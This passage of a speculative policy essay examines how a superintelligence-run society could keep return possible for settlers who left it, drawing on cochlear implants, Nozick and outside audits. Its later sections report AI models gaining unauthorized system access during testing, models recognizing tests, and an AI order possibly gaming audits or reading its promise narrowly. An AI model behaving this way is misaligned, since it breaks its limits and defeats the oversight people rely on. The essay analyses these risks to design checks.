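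Embryo editing is the worst case for her son. Suppose an unenhanced person scores 100 on an ability scale, and each year's edits add five points more than the previous year's, starting from year 0. A child conceived inside at the same time as him scores about 140, and one conceived in year 30 scores 250. When the younger group grow up, he will be 150 points behind them, and people his own age who were born inside will be 110 points behind, nearly three quarters of his gap.

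That gives many people inside a selfish reason to keep their institutions usable for those with outdated minds. Sparrow is less hopeful. He thinks obsolescence may weaken people's belief in equality, and that those who have fallen behind will take some comfort in meeting people with even older enhancements. If he is right, everyone else may take that comfort from meeting Ana's son.

### Cochlear implants and late adoption

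Cochlear implants let many deaf people hear by sending signals to the hearing nerve through electrodes in the inner ear, but people born deaf benefit less if they get them late. In 2010 John Niparko and colleagues reported on 188 deaf children who had received implants before the age of five at six American centres. Over three years, the children's comprehension of speech rose by 10.4 points a year on a standard scale, about twice the 5.4 points that their earlier scores predicted. For each year earlier that a child received the implant, comprehension rose by another 1.1 points a year.

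Families whose children got implants early may have differed in other ways, such as income, so age may not explain the whole difference. But recordings of brain activity also suggest that age matters. In 2002 Anu Sharma and colleagues reported on 104 children born deaf. Among those who had waited about three and a half years or less for an implant, the brain's response to speech sounds reached normal timing within six months. In those who had waited seven years or more, the response was still abnormal.

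Adults who lost their hearing after learning to speak often do well with a cochlear implant, even in old age, because their brains learned to process speech in childhood. Adults who were born deaf usually understand much less speech by sound alone with a first implant, although many value hearing voices and alarms. By analogy, an enhancement that strengthened the memory Ana already has might work at 60, but one that gave her an entirely new sense might not. Even her son, at 22, might be too old to gain a new sense.

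Early users of cochlear implants can still benefit from some newer technology. The electrodes usually stay in place for decades, but users can replace the external processor when a better one comes out. Designers of other enhancements could copy this by putting as little as possible into the permanent part.

Many people who identify as culturally Deaf decline cochlear implants for themselves or their children. They see themselves as a linguistic minority with nothing to repair, and sign languages are complete languages. They object to surgery on children too young to consent, and they fear that parents will rely on the implant and neglect signing, so that a child for whom it works badly grows up without fluency in any language. In 1991 the US National Association of the Deaf condemned the approval of implants for children, but it softened its position in 2000.

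More than 90 percent of deaf children have hearing parents, who often choose cochlear implants for them. As a result, a Deaf couple who refuse an implant for their daughter may find that her school for signing children has closed. Refusing a technology can become harder because other people accept it. Yet if the couple wait until she is 18 and can decide for herself, the implant will probably help her much less. Parents in Ana's settlement would face the same dilemma with any enhancement that must begin early.

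Amodei offers some hope for people who have missed such a window, suggesting that AI might find a way to return the adult brain to an earlier, more plastic state in which treatment could reshape it. He was writing about conditions such as psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities, and he calls himself "very uncertain" that it is possible, though his instinct is optimistic. The evidence from implants comes from today's methods and doesn't rule out better ones. But a brain that learns like a small child's might also lose memories and habits the way a small child's does, and Ana has 60 years of them to protect. No one should promise her son in year 8 that he can catch up at 22.

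### Enhancing people as they enter

The most direct way to close the gap would be to enhance Ana when she arrives. But if the AI order made this a condition of entry, and she had left to avoid enhancement, her right to return would be nearly useless to her. Even an optional enhancement can be hard to refuse. If she can't order a meal without an enhanced memory, she will eventually consent to one.

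A large change to Ana's mind also raises the question of whether she would still be there to benefit. If survival depends on continuity of memory and character, becoming much cleverer does not in itself end a person, since people survive growing from five to 25. But a child changes over twenty years and has few commitments to lose. If Ana's mental capacity tripled over a weekend, her marriage, her faith and her reasons for leaving might all seem childish to her. She would still legally be Ana and would probably be pleased with the result, but her husband could reasonably feel that she was gone.

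Smaller steps would reduce this danger. Ana could take one change at a time, reversible where possible, and live with it for six months before deciding on the next. Each choice would then be one she could nearly understand. However, every step alters the person who approves the following one, so twenty sensible decisions could change her in ways she would have refused at the start. Before the first step, she should write down what she wants to keep and choose a friend to read it back to her before each later step. The friend should have no veto, because that would bind Ana to what she used to want.

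Steps like these take years. Twenty steps of six months each would take ten years, and Ana would need another way to take part in the meantime. Enhancement could also make it impossible for her to go home, even if she had the right to, because she may find the settlement unbearable once she is used to ten people's worth of conversation at once.

### Keeping institutions that she can use

The AI order could instead keep some of its institutions usable for people like Ana. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 does something similar in workplaces by requiring employers to make reasonable accommodations, such as changed schedules, readers and interpreters, unless this would cause them undue hardship. Ana might get meetings at human speed, contracts that a person can read in an hour and a court that hears her case in spoken language.

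Jobs are probably the least important part of this. Amodei doesn't think life would lose its meaning if AI could do everything better than people. Most people today are not the best in the world at anything, and he thinks they get meaning mainly from their relationships. Ana needs friends and a say in local decisions more than she needs a job that a machine does better.

The small number of returners is a serious difficulty. On Martha's Vineyard, nearly everyone knew someone deaf and so had a reason to learn to sign. Even if all 10,000 leavers came back, they would be so few that hardly anyone inside would pick up the habit of talking at their speed. The AI order could encourage returners to live near each other, which would make ordinary conversation easy, but this might create a second settlement inside the border.

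The institutions could also continue to exist but lose their power. Suppose Ana sits on a town council where her enhanced colleagues settle everything among themselves in the four seconds before each meeting. They need not mean any harm, and she might take years to notice. One safeguard would be a rule that no decision counts until members have discussed it in a form that every member can follow. Everyone else would have to wait for her, so the rule should apply only to matters that can wait, such as planning and local taxes. Inspectors could then check how often an unenhanced member's objection had changed the result. If no objection had done so in ten years, her seat would give her no real power.

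### People and machines in between

Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997) imagines another solution. Some of its humans have kept the bodies and minds they inherited, and others have changed theirs so much that the two groups can no longer understand each other. A community called the bridgers have given themselves a range of intermediate minds, so that each can talk to others who are slightly different, and messages can pass along the chain between the two groups. Later, one bridger makes a series of modified copies of himself to communicate with aliens.

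A long chain can lose much of what people mean. If each bridger conveyed 95 percent of it, ten would convey about 60 percent and twenty about 36 percent. The chain would also need more bridgers whenever people at the top enhanced themselves further. The bridgers would have to keep minds that suit the gap, even if they would rather change. And understanding doesn't guarantee trust. When visitors from a society of software minds come to warn the novel's biological humans of an approaching disaster, many suspect a trick to lure them out of their bodies.

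However, the AI order might not have to ask anyone to become a bridger. If Sparrow is right, it will be full of people with enhancements from year 5, year 10 and year 20 who can't update them. They will understand both Ana and the newest cohort better than the two understand each other. An economy that has no other use for their outdated abilities could pay them well to act as bridgers.

AI interpreters would be cheaper and would never tire. They would also be common, since everyone inside would need them. Ana's neighbours may think several times as fast as she does, but the superintelligence that runs their courts is far beyond them too, and it must already explain its decisions in terms they can follow. Explaining the same decisions to Ana might take only a little more work.

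An interpreter could control almost everything Ana learned about the society and everything its members heard from her. It could make a bad law sound harmless or turn her angry objection into a polite question. This could happen without anyone planning it, because an interpreter that aims to keep its user content may leave out whatever upsets her. She should be able to choose between interpreters built and run by separate organizations, and to ask a human bridger to check a sample of their work. Interpreters should also tell her when they have left something out. Even then, she could become so dependent on them that she mostly listened to other people's debates and seldom influenced them.

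### A route for Ana and a route for her son

Ana should start with adapted institutions and an interpreter, and have a bridger she can call on when she doubts what the interpreter tells her. The AI order should offer her mental enhancements only if she asks about them, which she may never do, and begin with reversible ones. Her friendships, her marriage and her view of the world all formed in the mind she has now. If treatment for ageing gives her another century, she can take thirty years to decide, and the permanent enhancements will probably be better by then.

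Her son needs the same help at first, but he should hear about enhancement soon after he arrives. He never refused it, and he may be nearing any age limit on changing his brain while he settles in. An interpreter might serve Ana well among a few old friends, but it would suit him less, because he will be looking for a partner and a place in public life among people who don't need one. After about a year, once he knows some people with enhancements and some without, he could begin with small reversible steps. If doctors found that one permanent change had to happen before he was 25, he would have to decide sooner, and they should tell him as soon as he arrived.

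They may drift apart. If he goes much further than she does, he will one day need a bridger to talk to his own mother, or will have to slow down for her as people do for a small child. He might choose to stop at a point where they can still argue over dinner. Ana will want him to, and the AI order should leave the two of them to work that out.

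## Deciding who must keep return possible, and checking that it is

Most of what Ana and her son would need on arrival has to exist before they ask for it. Someone must invest the reserve, send a letter every ten years and maintain a court that hears cases at human speed, even if hardly anyone from the settlement uses them for three decades. In a fast-changing society, a right to return can stop working without anyone deciding to end it, so governments can't protect it mostly by doing nothing, as they can with some rights, such as freedom of worship.

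### Why leaving people alone is not enough

Suppose the AI order promises in year 0 to turn nobody away, but never checks that people can still return. An office might close, a form might change, or the last official who speaks the settlement's dialect might retire. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that some such change blocks return, and nobody fixes it, the chance that return is still possible in year 30 is about 21 percent. If someone tested the process every year and fixed what had broken, the chance would never fall much below 95 percent.

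The AI order also causes most of the changes that block people's return. Under English law, a farmer may plough up a public footpath across his field if he can't conveniently avoid it, but he must make the path usable again, normally within 14 days. By the same reasoning, the AI order may keep changing at any speed, provided it keeps restoring the way back.

The gap is unlikely to close by itself. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that who ends up with star systems will depend heavily on who had them first, even if people later trade them or give them away. Ana can't close the gap from outside. *Exit Voice and Empire* (2014) argues that when one group is hugely dominant, people usually do better to stay and try to change it than to build their own, because size brings advantages such as common roads, laws and measures. But Ana has no vote in the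 society she left, and 10,000 settlers who avoid AI can't build a rival to it.

The opposing case is that people who left have no claim on permanent service, and that progress does not injure those who miss it. An employee who resigns can't expect the firm to keep his old software running in case he comes back, and Ana knew that the society would change without her. The duty would also have no end date, so it would bind people born after the promise was made.

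This is a good argument against a duty to stop changing, but upkeep requires much less. If 1,000 people inside worked on it full time, they would be one in 8 million of the population. The employee can also look for another firm, but only the AI order can offer what Ana wants. It has also had the use of resources that were partly hers. Those born inside inherit these resources, and it seems fair that they inherit the obligation too, as someone who inherits a farm inherits the footpath across it. The argument from choice doesn't apply to Ana's son at all.

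Another worry is that any body strong enough to guarantee return is also strong enough to interfere with the people it protects. How serious this worry is depends on the kind of guarantor.

### Nozick's framework

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a minimal state that protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Robert Nozick*, he hoped to persuade readers that such a state could be a framework for many communities that together make up a kind of utopia. The communities need not be libertarian themselves, and in a passage reproduced in the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he allows that perhaps none will choose to be.

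Nozick reached this framework through a thought experiment, which *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) describes. In it, you can imagine any world you would like to live in, with whatever inhabitants you choose. They have the same power, so anyone who would prefer a different world can imagine one and move there. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine a lasting alternative they would rather live in.

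The condition protects people who want to leave a community, but it makes it hard for people to join one. If your neighbours would be happier without you, they can imagine the same world minus you and move there. People therefore end up only where others want them, and Nozick argues that they can expect to get roughly as much from a community as they add to it. Where machines do the work, Ana adds very little. She could be free to leave the settlement at any time and still find no better place that would take her.

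Some admirers of the framework noticed the gap. *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009) argues that a real version would have to make entry easier as well as exit, and would need a way to settle disputes between communities.

Chandran Kukathas defends only a formal right to leave. According to *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, he thinks even a minimal state is poorly suited to protecting exit. It would have to collect taxes, which might destroy communities that produce no significant surplus. It would also have to make rulings about exit, and each ruling would give it a reason to look into how a community lives. The AI order can easily solve the tax problem by paying for everything and charging the settlement nothing, but the rulings are harder to avoid.

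### A central government that protects exit

Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) comes closer to a duty of admission. A wizard reveals a chain of unsettled islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to support itself, and each group lives by its own rules. A central government called UniGov stops the islands from invading or polluting each other, and from broadcasting to islands that don't want to listen. Its most important job is to protect children who grow up on an island that doesn't suit them. Anyone can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out, and UniGov burns down any city that tries to prevent this. A UniGov teacher also teaches every child about the other islands and explains where to go to leave. The private meeting at age 12 would serve the same purpose in Ana's settlement.

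Islands may refuse newcomers, however. Only the capital, which UniGov runs as a neutral option, has committed to admitting anyone who wants to come. Ana could move to the AI order whenever she liked if it were the capital, but if it were another island, it could turn her away despite her free ticket.

Alexander himself doubts that people use exit rights much. Americans can drive to any of 50 states with different laws, and many threaten to move to Canada, but few move for political reasons. Property, friends, family and jobs keep them in place. If the settlers are similar, only a few will apply in most years, and the AI order could neglect its duty for a long time before enough people noticed.

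*Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* asks who would serve in UniGov's army, who would control it, and who would choose the teachers and the curriculum. The islanders pay taxes to UniGov but seem to have no say in it. A commenter replied that a model can clarify a problem without answering every question about the real world. That is a reasonable defence of a thought experiment, but anyone designing a guarantee of return has to answer the critic's questions.

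One answer is to give the guarantor a single task. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* compares UniGov to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which tries to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The essay argues that if activists used the agency to promote feminism in Iran, it would lose its credibility and Iran would get nuclear weapons. By this reasoning, a guarantor of return should take no position on the settlement's marriages or farming methods. But the essay concedes that powerful countries can ignore the IAEA. UniGov is stronger than any island, but a guarantor of return would have to supervise the AI order, which is stronger than everyone else combined.

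The same difference makes interference less of a worry. To protect exit, a guarantor must be able to overrule people in the settlement who try to stop someone leaving. To protect admission, it works mostly on the AI order's offices, records, courts and reserve. It needs little in the settlement beyond the meetings with children, the letters, some schooling and a safe way to the gate, so it can be quite weak there. But it will probably be too weak inside the AI order, which is the more serious problem.

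Ramsahoye warns that closed borders leave people "locked-out" as well as locked in, and endorses an "Internet Government", a virtual parliament in which AI representatives speak for each culture. This would give the settlers a voice in decisions, but they would first have to trust an AI to speak for them, and many left because they lacked that trust.

### Which costs someone must offset

Kukathas would have no guarantor. *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) describes a society of many associations that tolerate one another, where no authority is entitled to make them just. He thinks Okin's demand for a realistic right to leave would justify far too much intrusion.

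The political philosopher Brian Barry, in *Culture and Equality* (2001), took a position between the two by sorting the costs of leaving into three kinds. Intrinsic costs are part of what leaving means. A Catholic expelled from the Church loses its sacraments, and no state can supply them. Associative costs come from other people exercising their own freedom, as when old friends stop visiting. Such choices may be regrettable, but the state shouldn't forbid them. External costs are losses that the group had no right to impose, such as dismissal from an unrelated job, and the state should prevent or compensate for them.

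The hard cases concern property. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada denied former members of a Hutterite colony in Manitoba any share of its assets. The colony, a religious farming community that owns everything in common, had expelled them after they joined another church. On a formal view, they had always been free to leave because nobody physically stopped them, but someone who must leave with no money after years of farm work may reasonably feel that they were not free.

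Barry's scheme deals with leaving a group, but it is more useful to a returner when it is applied to entry as well. Ana can't live inside the AI order and still have a life free of AI, and nobody can compensate her for that. Her new neighbours may not want her as a friend, which is up to them. But the AI order created obstacles like a missing file, a five-year wait for treatment or a contract she can't read, and it should remove them. It should also compensate her if the settlement's council keeps her house, since doing so would cost it almost nothing and avoid a fight with the council.

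Even Kukathas's position partly supports a duty to admit. In a 1992 article, "Are There Any Cultural Rights?", he wrote that the most important condition for a substantive freedom to leave a group is a wider society that is open to those who leave. He could take this openness for granted because a market society usually has a use for newcomers, but an automated society may not. If the AI order refused to admit people, Ana's freedom to leave the settlement would be worth nothing even on the most minimal account of that freedom, so someone who holds Kukathas's view has a reason to want the AI order to stay open.

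Some writers value openness for its benefits to society as a whole. Ramsahoye connects Nozick's framework with "viatopia", the philosopher William MacAskill's term for a society that hasn't settled on a final form but is well placed to reach a very good one. In his 2026 writing on life after superintelligence, MacAskill suggests that such a society should preserve a wide variety of possible futures, help people reflect on their values, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. This supports keeping return possible, since people who can compare two ways of life can judge both better. But humanity could keep its options open without keeping Ana's open. A sealed galaxy, for example, would preserve a different future very well even though nobody in it could leave. A guarantee of return therefore has to name the individuals it protects.

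### Whether an AI's promise could last

Human institutions rarely keep a promise unchanged for a century, because officials die and their successors have other priorities. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could remove most of the usual causes of such changes. An institution could specify its aims in great detail and store them digitally in many places, with error-correcting codes. AI systems that don't age could carry out the aims, compare themselves with stored originals and restore any copy that had drifted. In unforeseen situations, they could run a preserved copy of the original system and consult it. The report concludes that such an institution could last for millions of years and plausibly for trillions.

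This case was once much less developed. *Weak point in "most important century"* called its author's earlier treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" and could point only to some informal notes by Riedel.

Ana needs the promise to last only 30 years, but small risks add up even over that time. If a promise has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it has a 74 percent chance of lasting 30 years and a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. For it to have a 99 percent chance of lasting a century, the yearly risk has to be about one in 10,000.

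Copying a promise perfectly also helps only if the AI had the right aims to begin with and people could tell that it did. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (having aims their developers did not intend). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do so much harm. They judged the evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Limited capability would not be a reason to trust a promise made by a superintelligence.

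Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two relevant limitations. Models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models get larger, so one version's good behaviour may be weak evidence about the next. Models may also recognize tests more often than the company believes.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models being tested without their usual cyber safeguards gained access to real computer systems without permission. It attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. An AI order whose main task was to satisfy its residents might reason in the same way and conclude that a promise to "admit" Ana meant only letting her stand inside the gate.

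These systems are far weaker than a superintelligence, and their faults don't show that one would break a promise. But nobody today could verify such a promise to the standard of one failure in 10,000 years, so it would be unwise to rely on the AI's commitment alone.

A promise that can never be changed would also preserve its drafting errors, such as leaving out people who married into the settlement. One solution is to let people inside improve the terms whenever they like but weaken them only with the consent of each person affected. Children who are not yet born can't consent, so their terms could be improved but not weakened.

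### Who should do the checking

The AI order should carry out the duty and pay for it, because it controls re-entry and causes most of the obstacles. Someone else has to check that it does so. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies give embedded outside evaluators, such as METR, access like employees', comparing them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) answers in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A bank can't revoke its supervisors' powers, because they come from the law.

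METR's reports show how much depends on the terms of access. For the misalignment review, the researchers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw much more. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR had kept the right to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The wider access seems to have been useful. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's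 early warning threshold.

A body that checks the right to return should have stronger terms. The AI order should not be able to dismiss it, cut its budget or edit its findings. Its money should come from a fund the AI order sets up in year 0, and its members should include settlers, returners and people who have always lived inside. There is also less reason for secrecy here than in Anthropic's case, because no competitor would gain from learning how long Ana waited. Her privacy is the only good reason to withhold a fact about her.

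A checker could catch neglect, gradual drift and hostile votes, which need no bad faith on the AI's part and are probably more likely than a deliberate breach. But no checker could force a superintelligence to keep a promise it had decided to break. Publicity would help if people inside still cared about the promise. It would also help to admit by default any applicant whose request is still undecided 60 days after she confirmed it.

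### Six checks

The checker can learn most of what it needs from counts and interviews that people can carry out without trusting the AI's account of itself.

| Check | What to measure | The failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Trial returns | Whether applicants who secretly report to the checker get in and get what the terms promise | A right that exists only on paper |
| Waiting time | Months from request to admission, including the longest case | Refusal by delay |
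| Refusals | Share of requests refused, and share abandoned | A gate that is closing, or officials who discourage people |
| Reserve | Each claimant's holding as a share of average wealth inside | A claim that growth has eroded |
| Gap in ability | How many everyday tasks a returner can complete with the help on offer | Membership without any real part in society |
| Complaints | Number received, upheld and remedied by an independent hearing officer | Harm that the other checks missed, or a complaints system nobody can use |

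Trial returns are the most important check and the easiest to spoil. An AI that recognizes a test could treat the tester well and everyone else badly, so the testers should be real applicants who have privately agreed to tell the checker what happens to them. In a year when nobody applies, a volunteer can go and come home afterwards. The checker also needs enough trials. If one applicant in ten runs into serious trouble, the checker has a 35 percent chance of missing the problem with ten trials and a 4 percent chance with thirty. The sample should include people who are ill, people who come alone and people born outside.

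The refusal rate is misleading when people give up before anyone refuses them. Suppose 100 people ask about returning, 40 apply and 38 get in. The refusal rate is 5 percent, but 62 of the 100 are still outside. Some will have changed their minds, which is their right, so the checker has to ask them why they didn't return.

The ability check should have Ana rent a home, dispute a bill, follow a council meeting and get a doctor to explain a treatment. It should not test her intelligence, since nobody promised her that she would be as clever as her neighbours. People inside should attempt the same tasks, because if they fail too, the problem is with the institution rather than the returner.

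### The checks in year 30

Ana mentioned in her letter that 212 people had come from the settlement. The table gives invented results for the first and third decades of the guarantee.

| | Years 0–9 | Years 20–29 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial returners admitted | 20 of 20 | 27 of 30 |
| Typical wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| Longest wait | 9 months | 26 months |
| Requests refused | 0 of 60 | 2 of 92 |
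| Requests abandoned | 2 of 60 | 16 of 92 |
| Reserve per founder at the end of the decade, compared with an average share | 79% | 50% |
| Everyday tasks completed with help | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Complaints received | 14 | 0 |

An official defending the AI order could truthfully report that it had refused only 2 percent of requests in the third decade, that the typical wait had grown by a month, that the reserve was 1,300 times larger than in year 0, and that nobody had complained.

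The checker would reach a different conclusion. Almost one applicant in five failed to get in. Three of those who gave up were trial returners, and all three reported being stopped by a form that requires an identity code people inside receive at birth. The reserve earned 27 percent a year while total wealth grew by 30 percent a year, so each founder's share has fallen to half of what was promised. Restoring it for all 10,000 founders would take one part in 1.6 million of the wealth inside. The complaints stopped in year 19, when the hearing office began to accept them only through a memory implant.

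Ana can act on these findings because the checker sends them to the settlement with her letter. She applies, and the AI order tops up her share and gives her a paper form. She confirms her request after six months and could move in the seventh.

Her son's case is more worrying. The two people refused were both born in the settlement, as he was, and only eight people born there had applied, so the refusal rate for that group was 25 percent. Neither could prove who their parents were. He has no birth record either, because the settlement never agreed to keep a register. The hearing officer accepts a midwife's notebook and a DNA test that matches him with Ana, and requires the AI order to admit him and reopen the two earlier cases. One of those applicants has since married in the settlement and no longer wants to come. The other, who has waited four years, arrives the same week as Ana and her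 son.
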